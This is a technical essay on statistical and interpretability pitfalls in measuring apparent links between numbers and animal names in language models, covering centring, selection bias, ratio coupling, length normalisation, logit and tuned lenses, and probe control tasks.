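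With only two animals, the residuals in each column are always equal and opposite, so they don't show whether A is positively linked to the octopus or negatively linked to the peacock. A bigger table mostly solves this. If one pair has a real link of size *L* in a table of *m* animals and *k* numbers, centring leaves a residual of *L*(1 − 1/*m*)(1 − 1/*k*) for that pair. This is a third of *L* in the table above, but 94% of *L* with 18 animals and 1,110 numbers.

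Double centring also gives the same result for logits and log probabilities when each number is a single token. Under a given prompt, the two differ by the same amount for every number, and subtracting the row mean removes this difference.

The correlation of 0.109 between forward and reverse scores in the smaller Llama model could also come from the numbers' general effects, which Velmurugan's scores still include. Suppose some numbers score high after any animal instruction, and the same numbers, placed in the system message, make the model more likely to answer with any animal's name. Forward and reverse scores would then correlate for every animal, even if no number were associated with a particular one. Centring both tables before correlating them would remove this effect. A quicker check is to correlate the owl's forward scores with the eagle's reverse scores. If mismatched animals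 correlate about as well as matched ones, the correlation doesn't come from associations between particular numbers and animals.

Velmurugan ran this kind of control on a different measure, how well the similarity of output vectors predicts the reverse scores. Subtracting the average correlation obtained with the other 17 animals' vectors reduced the average correlation from 0.188 to 0.155 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.108 to 0.046 in the 70-billion-parameter model. More than half of the larger model's correlation was therefore not specific to the animal.

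Centring assumes that the general effects add, but they may multiply. If the peacock instruction affects the model more strongly than the octopus one, any number that responds to animal instructions will respond more to the peacock one. Some of this effect survives double centring, as residual rows that are scaled or mirrored copies of one another. Subtracting this common pattern as well corrects for it. Rows may also resemble each other because a number is linked to a category of animals. If the owl and eagle instructions both make 087 more likely, the link may be with birds, and a table whose only bird is the owl would make it look like a link with owls.

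### Picking the largest of many

When a search covers 1,110 numbers, the highest score is usually far above the mean even if all the scores are noise. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest score is below *x* only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(*x*)^1,110, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single score is below *x*. Setting this to one half gives *x* ≈ 3.23, so the highest score is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. That would be a striking result for a number chosen in advance. Across all 19,980 pairs of 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the highest score is typically about 4 standard deviations above the mean.

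The noise here comes from differences in how prompts are worded. One way of telling a model to love owls might favour 087 and another 312, for reasons unrelated to owls. Rerunning the same prompt is not a replication, because it gives essentially the same logits and so the same winning number every time. The correction is to choose the pairs on one set of prompts and test them on another.

A selected pair should be expected to get weaker in the second test, even if the link is real. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, analyse this problem for repeated biological measurements. They define repeatability as the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences:

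$$R = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + \delta^2}$$

Here γ² is the variance of the true values and δ² is the variance of the measurement error. In the blood-pressure example, *R* is about 0.69. For number scores, the error would be whatever part of the score changes with the wording of the prompt. If *R* were 0.25, a number chosen for scoring 3.2 standard deviations above the mean would average about 0.8 standard deviations above it on new prompts. If *R* were zero, it would fall back to the mean. A large drop therefore doesn't refute a link, as long as the new average is still clearly above the mean.

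Searching for combinations of variables makes the selection problem worse. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) describes a dataset with 47,292 candidate variables, from which a standard method selected 25 genes. Predictions from those genes had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed outcome. Whether that is impressive depends on the distribution of the best correlation that a search of this size finds by chance, and the paper's aim is to derive that distribution. Chance correlations grow quickly with the number of variables combined. An auditor who looks for a set of numbers that jointly identifies "owl" has the same problem, with fewer candidates.

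To check for selection among animals, Chauhan and Shah measured 56 animals and found that the four they attribute to Zur and colleagues' work were not unusually strong (permutation test, p = 0.21). This is some evidence against cherry-picking, but a test on four animals would detect only a large difference.

Selection among numbers is a harder objection to dismiss. Chauhan and Shah report that 52 of the 56 animals (93%) rose above their base rate, but each animal's figure is the largest over the numbers tested. If every number were as likely to lower an animal's probability as to raise it, and the numbers acted independently, the best of four would exceed the base rate 94% of the time. The size of the rises is better evidence than the number of animals that rose. The rise was more than tenfold for 35 animals, and about 450-fold for hawks and 500-fold for eagles, which small random shifts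 don't produce. Comparing these rises with the maximum over equally many randomly chosen numbers would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected numbers.

Their comparison with a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, can't replace that check. Of 20 animals, 18 exceeded their base rate in the instruction-tuned Llama, but only 1 did in the base model. A general shift could produce this difference even though the selection was the same in both models. If "you love *n*" lowers every animal's probability in the base model and raises most of them in the tuned one, the best number will fall short of the base rate in the base model and exceed it in the tuned one. Chauhan and Shah suggest a neutral instruction, such as "the number is *n*", as a control to separate a response to talk of love from instruction-following in general.

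### Ratios that contain the base rate

Dividing by the base rate is necessary for comparing numbers, but it causes a problem when a researcher asks whether rare animals have stronger links. Let *Q* be an animal's base rate and *P* its probability after the number instruction. The usual score is log(*P*/*Q*), or log *P* − log *Q*. A plot of this score against log *Q* therefore has log *Q* on both axes, with a minus sign on the score axis.

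Suppose that log *P* and log *Q* are independent and have the same variance σ². Then:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log P - \log Q,\ \log Q) = -\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\log P - \log Q) = 2\sigma^2$$

$$\mathrm{corr} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

The base rate appears to explain half of the variance in the score, although *P* is unrelated to *Q*. Statisticians have known about this effect since Karl Pearson's 1897 paper, and Fontanari and Santos use its modern name, mathematical coupling. In a related example from *Ratios* (2007), dividing the numbers of babies and storks by the number of women can make the two ratios correlate even if storks have no effect on births. The accepted remedy is to use the original counts and include the number of women in the regression as a separate variable.

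Chauhan and Shah found this pattern in their own data. The base rate accounted for 69.9% of the variance in the log ratio, but only 9.3% of the variance in the absolute lift, *P* − *Q*. For a third measure, the change in log odds, the figure was 70.2%, as expected, because log odds and log probability are almost equal when probabilities are small. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the apparent bias towards rare animals is largely an artefact of the metric.

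The algebra is right, but it explains less of Chauhan and Shah's result than the drop in R² suggests. If *P* and *Q* were independent, the slope of log(*P*/*Q*) on log *Q* would be −1. They report −0.545. The slope of log *P* on log *Q* is always 1 higher, so it is 0.455. Together with the R² of 0.699, this implies a correlation of about 0.79 between log *P* and log *Q*. Animals that are common under the neutral prompt stay fairly common after the number instruction, so treating *P* and *Q* as independent describes these data poorly.

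They also mention another interpretation of the slope. If the instruction added the same amount to every animal's logit, the log ratio would be the same for all rare animals, and the slope would be zero. Against that baseline, a negative slope would mean that rare animals really receive larger shifts.

Absolute lift distorts in the opposite direction, making a uniform effect look like a bias towards common animals. If an instruction multiplies every small probability by ten, an animal that starts at 0.0001 gains 0.0009, while one that starts at 0.01 gains 0.09, which is 100 times as much. Absolute lift is also nearly useless for forward queries, where a number can become a hundred times more likely and still gain less than 0.0001.

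Absolute lift doesn't remove the coupling either, because *P* − *Q* still contains *Q*. Fontanari and Santos study exactly this case, in which the difference between a later and an earlier measurement is plotted against the earlier one. The coupling is weak if the base rates vary much less than the later probabilities, which may be true here. The R² could also be low because a few animals with very large lifts dominate the straight-line fit.

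Chauhan and Shah's counts are also puzzling. They report that 41 of 56 animals (73%) are above the base rate by absolute lift, and call this more conservative than the 93% from the ratio. But *P*/*Q* is greater than 1 exactly when *P* − *Q* is greater than 0, so the two metrics must give the same count for the same probabilities, even after taking the maximum over numbers. Something other than the metric must differ between the two counts, perhaps the numbers that went into them.

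Regressing log *P* on log *Q* and comparing the slope with 1 is cleaner, since no term then appears on both sides. But if base rates change with the wording of the neutral prompt, the measured *Q* is partly noise, which still flattens the slope even if the instruction affects all animals alike. Fontanari and Santos show that the expected slope of the change on the baseline is then *R* − 1. With their blood-pressure figure of 0.69, a slope of −0.31 would be expected even with no effect. For unstable wording alone to produce −0.545, *R* would have to be about 0.46. Rewording the neutral prompt a few dozen times and measuring how much the animals' base rates change would give an estimate of *R*.

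Fontanari and Santos advise leaving the data uncorrected and comparing the raw slope with *R* − 1. They show that a popular correction is biased and an unbiased alternative is too noisy for small or moderate samples.

A shared term can create a false association between two quantities even when neither is a ratio. In Velmurugan's patching experiment, the first formula compared two quantities that both contained the recipient's score, and it failed a control that shuffled the donors. Velmurugan replaced it with a regression that has the recipient's score as a separate variable. Shuffling is an easy test for this problem because it breaks any real connection but keeps the one created by the shared term.

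### Numbers with different token counts

The two Qwen models split numbers into digits, so a number's score is a sum of log probabilities. Many people divide such a sum by the number of tokens, so that long strings don't lose out. In Velmurugan's measurements, the choice between the sum and the per-token average changed the sign of the association:

| Forward score for strings of one to three digits | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
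|---|---|---|
| Summed | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Averaged per token | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| Standardised within each width | −0.049 | −0.032 |

A researcher who looked only at the middle row might announce that Qwen has the same kind of association as Llama, and a stronger one in the larger model. The last row shows that it isn't there among numbers of the same width. (Within one width, summing and averaging differ only by a constant factor, so standardising makes them identical.)

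The law of total covariance explains the reversal. For a forward score *X*, a reverse score *Y* and a width *w*:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid w)\right] + \mathrm{Cov}_w\left(\mathbb{E}[X \mid w],\ \mathbb{E}[Y \mid w]\right)$$

The first term is the average relationship among numbers of the same width. The second comes entirely from differences between the widths' averages. The invented figures below show how averaging can flip the second term. After "My favorite animal is the", a digit is very unlikely, but once the model has one digit, another is fairly likely to follow. Suppose the first digit has a log probability of −12 and each later one −2.3:

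| Width | Strings | Mean forward score, summed | Mean forward score, per token | Mean reverse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −12.0 | −12.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 100 | −14.3 | −7.15 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | −16.6 | −5.53 | −4.6 |

Longer strings have lower summed scores but higher per-token scores, because the later digits are easier to predict than the first and raise the average. In this example, longer numbers in the system message happen to give the animal a slightly higher score. The between-width term is therefore −0.053 for summed scores and +0.048 for per-token scores.

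Suppose the covariance of the summed scores is −0.03 within every width. Dividing the scores by token count shrinks the average within-width covariance to −0.011. The total covariance is −0.083 for the summed scores and +0.037 for the averaged ones, so averaging makes the association appear positive although it is negative at every width. Over nine tenths of the positive between-width term comes from the 110 shorter strings, which are only a tenth of the data. Using numbers of a single width, or standardising both scores within each width, avoids this problem.

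Summed scores also have a length problem. Velmurugan's formula adds up only the scores of a string's digits, so the score for "08" also counts replies that continue to "087". A string can therefore never score lower than a longer string that begins with it. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, include the tokens that end an answer, which separates "08" from "087" but adds another term that depends on length.

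The same problem arises when researchers use language models to sort texts into categories. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that summed scores made Llama 3.1 8B choose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging the scores moved the bias to labels with predictable endings. For instance, "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the label's average score.

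Their solution is to average first and then divide by the label's averaged probability on empty or meaningless input. Over eight datasets, the mean F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives every category equal weight) was 54.2 with summed scores, 54.7 with averaging alone and 63.5 with both steps. Dividing by the base rate without averaging scored only 15.4, because it favoured long labels regardless of the text. In number tests with strings of mixed widths, the base-rate correction can likewise create a preference for long strings.

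A related method, used by Cook and Song, scores only the tokens where the candidate labels differ, because the others carry no information. When they asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, averaging over only these tokens instead of all tokens raised accuracy from 0.681 to 0.715. In plain text, accuracy was 0.723 either way. This method can't help with the Qwen comparison, because every position in a three-digit string has ten possible continuations, so no digit is forced.

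No single correction for length works everywhere. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that per-token averaging over-corrects in a grammar test, where two-token singular verbs always scored above one-token plural verbs after early training. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often but not always beat dividing by tokens on two benchmarks. In Llama, all 1,110 numbers are single tokens, so per-token averaging changes nothing, but dividing by one, two or three characters would bring the width problem back.

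Scoring choices can also reverse conclusions on ordinary benchmarks. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ranked six Norwegian language models using two reasonable setups and got largely opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.6). The setups differed in more than length normalisation, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

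### Several wordings for one answer

A model that favours owls can answer "owl", "owls", "Owl" or "barn owl". The probability of an owl answer is split among these, and a reverse query usually scores only one of them. Suppose that "owl" and "barn owl" each have a probability of 1.0% under a neutral prompt, and that with some number in the system message they have 1.8% and 0.2%. A test that scores only "owl" would show an 80% rise, even though the total for owls hasn't changed and the number has only affected which name the model uses.

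*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem for multiple-choice questions. A model asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water may put much of its probability on "bathtub". If the only correct option on the list is "whirlpool bath", a rarer phrase, the model can give it a lower probability than "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral phrase from the same kind of task. This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues.

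This is the usual base-rate correction, and it doesn't add up the probabilities of the different wordings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that it introduces another kind of competition, between questions. An answer that suits many questions has a high base rate, so the correction lowers its score even where it is correct. The correction makes no difference in the owl example, because 1.8% is still 1.8 times the base rate of "owl".

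The direct remedy is to list the wordings of each answer and add their probabilities. Nobody can list every wording, but Wiegreffe and colleagues show that the missing ones can't have more total probability than the listed answers leave over. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if synonyms of "puddle" had all of that, they would bring its total to only 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath".

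The same reasoning applies to hidden associations. Zur and colleagues found that the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. If "cat" and a list of other animals covered 95% of the probability under the neutral prompt, other wordings for cats could hold at most 5%. The total probability for cats would then have risen from at most 6% to at least 90%, which a shift between different words for cats could not explain. If "cat" had risen only from 1% to 2%, the increase could have come from those other wordings, so we could not tell whether the total had risen.

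Careful prompts reduce competition between wordings before any scoring. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) keeps the format consistent and matches the spaces in front of words, because a word with a leading space is often a different token from the same word without one. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests, putting the options and two worked examples in the prompt helped a lot. For instruction-tuned models, competition between wordings could then have changed at most 5% of the predictions. But naming the animals in the prompt may change the association being tested, so in a reverse query it is safer to add up the probabilities of each animal's different wordings.

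### Links learned from ordinary text

A pair can pass all of these checks and still provide little evidence about output vectors. The number 747 may lead to "eagle" because of the aeroplane, and 121 to owls because of the plate in the old bird book. A reader commenting on *Was it owl a dream* similarly suggested that the digits of 087 roughly imitate the letters OWL, as in internet slang that replaces letters with numerals. Training data contains plenty of such writing, so models could have learned the connection from it.

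If these explanations are right, the links are real, so double centring won't remove them and they should reappear on new prompts. But the links can exist even if the output vectors don't overlap, because the model's layers can turn 747 into "aeroplane", then "flying" and finally "eagle".

The eagle is an awkward example because rare answers reach large ratios more easily. Chauhan and Shah name 747 and eagles as one of the standard pairs, and eagles have the largest ratio they list, at about 500. Hawks come next at about 450. Two birds of prey at the top of the list would fit a link through flight, but both are also rare answers.

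A researcher can look for signs of an ordinary link in the outputs for related prompts. If aeroplanes connect 747 to eagles, then 737, 787 and the word "Boeing" should also make "eagle" more likely, and 747 should make other flying animals more likely. If 087 makes "owl" more likely because it looks like OWL, digit strings that resemble other animals' names should do the same for those animals.

Testing other model families also helps. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a link from a book or internet slang should appear in several of them, as the link for 121 apparently does. A link that depends on how one model happened to arrange its output vectors is less likely to appear in others. This test isn't conclusive, because similar training text could also lead different models to similar arrangements. Finding out whether 747 and "eagle" overlap requires comparing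 their output vectors.

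## Reading an association inside the model without changing it

Anyone who has a model's weights can check whether the output vectors for "747" and "eagle" overlap. They can also save the hidden states while the model processes a prompt and search them for signs of "eagle", using either the model's own output vectors (the logit lens) or a small classifier fitted to the states (a trained probe).

### What overlapping output vectors can do

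Suppose an instruction to love owls adds ε times the output vector of "owl" to the final hidden state *h*. The logit of 087 then changes by

$$w_{087}\cdot(h + \varepsilon\, w_{\text{owl}}) - w_{087}\cdot h = \varepsilon\,(w_{087}\cdot w_{\text{owl}})$$

Adding ε times the vector of 087 changes the logit of "owl" by the same amount, because the order of the vectors doesn't affect a dot product. The token entanglement hypothesis relies on this symmetry.

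Researchers usually report the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(w_a, w_n) = \frac{w_a\cdot w_n}{\|w_a\|\,\|w_n\|}$$

The cosine makes pairs easy to compare but leaves out the vectors' lengths. If two numbers have the same cosine with "owl" and one has an output vector twice as long, the push toward "owl" changes its logit twice as much. Dot products include the lengths, so they are also needed to find the numbers that an owl instruction raises most.

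The derivation applies only when both tokens are candidates for the same next token, as "owl" and 087 are in the forward query. As a forum reader objected, this leaves out the reverse query, where 087 appears earlier in the prompt. The logit of "owl" at the answer is then the dot product of the owl vector with *h*, which doesn't include the output vector of 087.

A number in the prompt enters the model as an input vector. The layers transform this vector, and attention, which moves information between positions, carries some of the result to the position where the model answers. Many models keep input and output vectors in separate matrices, but some, including the small Qwen3.5 model in Madl's experiments, use one matrix for both. In such a model, if the vectors for 087 and owl overlap, 087 starts out with a component along the owl vector, but at its own position rather than at the answer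 position.

Overlap could still contribute to the reverse query indirectly. A model that has just read "You love 087" may become more likely to write 087. That would push the final state along the vector of 087, which would also make "owl" more likely because the two vectors overlap.

Overlap between output vectors can't fully explain the strongest pairs. Chauhan and Shah found that a number instruction made "eagles" about 500 times more likely in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. If the softmax denominator barely changed, the logit of "eagles" rose by log 500, or about 6.2. If the number was 747, and the two output vectors are equally long with a generous cosine of 0.2, overlap could produce this rise only if the logit of 747 rose by 6.2/0.2 = 31. That would multiply the probability of 747 by about 3 × 10¹³. Since no probability can exceed 1, it would have had to start below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.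 A smaller cosine would require an even larger rise. It's much more likely that the layers turn 747 into a representation that directly raises the logit of "eagles". Reading the logit of 747 at the answer position would show which explanation holds for a given pair.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Zur and colleagues infer the overlap from the outputs, and their first post gives no cosine for any pair, including owl and 087. Another forum reader replied to their softmax bottleneck argument that vectors can be very nearly perpendicular even when there are far too many to be exactly so.

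The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 1/64, or 0.016. Among 1,110 random directions, the one closest to "owl" would typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with it.

We can also calculate how much overlap the bottleneck forces on a model. Take *N* output vectors and put the cosines of all pairs in an *N* × *N* matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to *N*. Because each vector has only *d* entries, at most *d* eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of all the squared cosines equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when those *d* eigenvalues are equal. It is then *N*²/*d*. Removing the diagonal and averaging over the remaining pairs gives

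$$\text{mean of } \cos^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N - d}{d\,(N - 1)}$$

Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so the square root of this bound is 0.015. The bottleneck therefore forces a typical overlap no larger than that between random directions.

Such small overlaps still have some effect. Suppose the owl instruction raises the logit of "owl" by 10 by pushing along its vector, and all output vectors are equally long. A number whose vector has a cosine of 0.016 with the owl vector gains 0.16, so it becomes about 17% more likely relative to a number whose vector is perpendicular. The best of 1,110 random numbers, with a cosine of 0.05, gains 0.5 and becomes about 65% more likely. Every animal would have such a "most entangled" number by chance. Over tens of thousands of samples, shifts of this size could leave a trace in a teacher's data, so chance overlap may matter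 to subliminal learning, but it can't produce a 500-fold rise.

Real output vectors aren't random. *Probability Signature* (2025) found that statistics of which tokens appear next to each other in the training text capture much of the similarity among output vectors. Tokens that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. This fits Madl's measurements, in which the nearest neighbours of "seven" were "eight", "nine" and "six", and 36 of the 40 output vectors closest to a digit belonged to other numbers. Large overlaps seem to come more from similar usage than from the bottleneck, and animals and numbers rarely appear in the same place in a sentence.

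The large overlaps also recur across models. Madl compared a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with another Pythia model trained separately on a deduplicated version of the same data. For each token studied, about 32 of the 40 nearest output vectors were the same in both. Agreement was similar with a 3-billion-parameter RedPajama model, which uses the same tokeniser but was trained completely separately.

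Strong overlap is therefore a poor explanation for a link that only one model has. Weak overlap could still explain one, since neighbours found in only one of the two Pythia models had cosines about 0.1 lower than those common to both. If owl and 087 overlap only slightly, that overlap could easily differ between models.

### How well similarity predicts behaviour

Velmurugan tests similarity by computing each animal's cosine with all 1,110 numbers and correlating these cosines with the animal's reverse scores. The average correlation fell from 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The interval for this drop is 0.035 to 0.127, and 14 of the 18 animals had lower correlations in the larger model.

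Similarity therefore accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in the smaller model and about 1% in the larger. The comparison with the other 17 animals' vectors showed that part of this share isn't specific to the animal. For names of several tokens, the test also averages the output vectors of all the tokens but scores only the first, so a "sea turtle" vector that is half "turtle" is paired with a score for "sea". This mismatch probably weakens the correlation somewhat, but it is the same in both models, so it doesn't obviously explain the drop.

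It's a little surprising that similarity predicts the reverse scores at all, given the position objection. In the smaller model, it predicts them slightly better than the forward scores do (0.188 against 0.109). One possible explanation is the repetition route. Another is that the training text shapes both the similarity and the reverse scores, so that one predicts the other without causing it. If a number and an animal appear in somewhat similar contexts, training may bring their output vectors together and also teach the layers to connect them.

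The cosine also measures overlap with the wrong vector in most cases. A real instruction adds some vector *u* to the final state, which changes each token's logit by the dot product of that token's vector with *u*. The calculation for owl and 087 holds only if *u* points in the same direction as the owl vector.

In experiments, Madl removed a token from the training signal and measured how much the other tokens' logits rose in the student. A single direction, *u*, read through the fixed output vectors, explained 99.5% of the variance in the rise. But the rise had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with a token's similarity to the removed one, so *u* was only loosely related to the removed token's output vector.

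Overlap mattered for the transfer in those experiments, but they involved changing the model's weights, so they don't show that overlap explains what happens when an unmodified model reads 087 in a prompt.

Velmurugan also checked whether similarity could predict which animals transfer to a student during training. In released results for 16 animals, with one training run each, the rank correlation was 0.562. After correction for multiple tests, this did not pass the threshold set in advance, so it is suggestive at best.

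### The same output vectors with different behaviour

Overlap alone doesn't produce the links, because two models with nearly the same output vectors can have very different links. Chauhan and Shah compared two versions of Llama 3.2 1B and found that 18 of 20 animals rose above their base rates in the instruction-tuned version, against 1 of 20 in the base version. Yet when they flattened each version's output matrix into a single list of entries, the correlation between the two lists was 0.979.

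A correlation of 0.979 means that tuning changed a typical output vector by about a fifth of its length. If those changes were random, most cosines would stay nearly the same. In this model's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of a given pair would move by only about 0.006, less than the spread expected from chance overlap.

But the correlation covers the whole vocabulary, so the vectors of 20 animals could change completely without visibly affecting it. Comparing the cosine similarity of each animal-number pair before and after tuning would be a better test, and it needs only the two published sets of weights.

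Chauhan and Shah conclude that the geometry is necessary for the effect but not sufficient. The comparison supports only the second claim, because both models have the geometry and so the experiment can't show what would happen without it.

The base model may also not treat "you love 087" as an instruction. If so, the difference between the two models should remain under the neutral control that Chauhan and Shah propose but haven't run, "the number is 087". If tuning instead created a specific response to talk of preferences, the neutral sentence should not raise any animal.

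### Reading the layers with the logit lens

Output vectors are fixed, so comparing them can't show what happens with a particular prompt. The logit lens applies the same vectors to hidden states from earlier layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total, and the model normally scores tokens only after the last addition. The logit lens scores them early, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

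$$q_{\ell,p}(a) = w_a \cdot N(h_{\ell,p})$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at position *p* after layer ℓ, and *N* is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the state to a standard size and weights its entries. When ℓ is the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual logit.

To look for a link, a researcher runs one prompt with the cue and one neutral prompt, applies the lens after every layer, and subtracts the neutral prompt's scores from the cue prompt's. If "owl" and 087 depend on a shared direction, the score differences for both should grow over the same layers.

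The re-analysis that found such different logit shifts for the peacock and the octopus also tried this on ten animals and the five numbers whose logits rose most for each. It fitted a straight line to each difference across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The slopes averaged 0.18 for the animals (standard deviation 0.08) and 0.03 for the 50 animal-number pairs (standard deviation 0.04). The animal's logit kept rising through the network while the numbers' logits stayed nearly flat, which the re-analysis presents as a reason to suspect that the model doesn't process the numbers in any relevant way.

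The flat lines are weaker evidence against overlap than they look. If the instruction pushes the state along the animal's vector, and the animal's and number's vectors are equally long, the number's slope should be the animal's slope multiplied by the cosine between the two vectors. A cosine of 0.05 predicts a slope of 0.009, and a cosine of 0.2 predicts 0.036. The observed average of 0.03 is therefore larger than chance overlap would produce. But numbers tend to rise and fall together, so numbers chosen at random might also average 0.03, in which case the selected numbers would not be unusual. The re-analysis gives no slopes for random numbers.

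The work took one night and, as its author stresses, proves nothing. It used a 1-billion-parameter model and assumed that the 8-billion-parameter model has the same entangled numbers. The slopes also don't fit well with the published logit changes. A slope of 0.03 per layer adds up to about half a logit over the model's 16 layers, but the published changes for the peacock are around 9. The published changes may have come from a different model, in which case the numbers picked from them may not be entangled in the model tested.

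Velmurugan used the lens on larger models for a different purpose. Velmurugan ran the reverse query with each of the 1,110 numbers and used the lens to score the animal after every layer, then correlated each layer's scores with the animal's final scores across the numbers. A high correlation means that the model's final answer is already readable at that layer.

With depth scaled from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, the area under this curve was 0.259 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.269 in the 70-billion-parameter one, a difference well within the uncertainty. If the correlation stayed at zero and then jumped to 1, an area of 0.26 would put the jump about three quarters of the way through the model. The measured curves agree with this, reaching half their final height at depths of 0.72 and 0.74, around layer 23 of 32 in the smaller model and layer 59 of 80 in the larger.

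These areas show when the answer becomes readable, but they aren't evidence of a link between particular animals and numbers. At the last layer, the lens performs the same calculation the model uses to produce its output, so the two must agree there. A pair with no special link would therefore also produce a rising curve.

The readings at the number's own position are more informative because they don't have to match the answer. Their areas were only 0.051 and 0.036, so the lens barely detects the upcoming animal there.

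A low reading can be a false negative, though, especially in early layers. The output vectors are suited to the final hidden states, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a different form. Suppose the output vector of "owl" is (1, 0), but an early layer represents owls by the direction (0, 1), which a later layer rotates to (1, 0). The logit lens gives a score of zero at the early layer even though the information is there. Subtracting the reading from a neutral prompt removes any constant error but doesn't correct for the rotation.

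Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens, which Velmurugan cites as a correction for this mismatch, learns a translation for each layer:

$$q^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,p}(a) = w_a \cdot N(A_\ell\, h_{\ell,p} + b_\ell)$$

Researchers fit the matrix *A* and the vector *b* on ordinary text so that the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the example, *A* would account for the rotation, and the lens would decode the early layer as "owl".

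Because the tuned lens is trained, it can learn to predict an answer before the model has computed it. For example, if states of a certain kind usually end in "owl", the lens can learn to predict "owl" from those states. Neither Velmurugan nor the one-night re-analysis used a tuned lens, so both may have missed associations in the early layers. Using both lenses would help. If only the tuned lens finds "owl", the information may be in a form the other lens can't read, or the tuned lens may be predicting an answer the model hasn't computed yet.

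### Trained probes and the answers they can learn

A trained probe goes further and drops the model's output vectors altogether. The simplest kind learns a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that turn a hidden state into probabilities for a set of labels:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

To look for a link between owl and 087, a researcher might save the hidden state for each number, label it with the animal that the number is supposed to favour, and train the probe to predict the label. This design is almost certain to produce an apparent association. There are 1,110 numbers, and each hidden state in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries, so even a linear probe has more adjustable weights per animal than examples. It can usually fit any assignment of animals to numbers, including a random one.

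Testing the probe on new prompts doesn't help if they contain the same numbers as the training prompts. The probe can recognise 087 in a new sentence and give the label it learned for 087, even if the model doesn't associate 087 with owls.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their original setting was grammar, where a probe predicts the part of speech of each word. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. The idea is that only the probe itself can have learned these labels, since the language model never saw them. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

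$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For the animal experiment, the control would assign each number a random animal. Suppose the real probe predicts the expected animal in 96% of new prompts and the control probe predicts its random animal in 95%. The selectivity is only one percentage point, so the 96% is not evidence that the model contains the association. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, the probe's success can't establish that the information is present, although it may still be there.

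More powerful probes make the problem worse. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective. The networks were more accurate on the harder task of predicting which words depend on which. Redesigning them made them more selective but slightly less accurate.

The control task also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts the labels by prompting the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier. The method reached 74.5% on a control task with random parts of speech, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. It was the worst probe tested by selectivity, but the best by another test in the same paper. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that the hidden states contain nothing useful for the random task. In fact, they identify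 the word, which makes the random label attached to it easy to look up.

Hidden states at a number's position nearly always identify the number, so the same difficulty arises with 087. A better test leaves some numbers out of the probe's training data. A probe can't predict random labels for those numbers better than chance, but a real animal direction in the hidden states should carry over to them.

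*Refit the Probe* (2026) used such a control on small models that tracked, among other things, whether a running count was odd or even. The control probes, trained on labels shuffled between whole sequences, averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The real probes reached at least 99.97%.

What to shuffle depends on the shortcut the researcher wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a reasoning chain into another run would lead to the right answer. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position.

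One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one. An equivalent control for numbers would shuffle the animals only among numbers with the same length or first digit.

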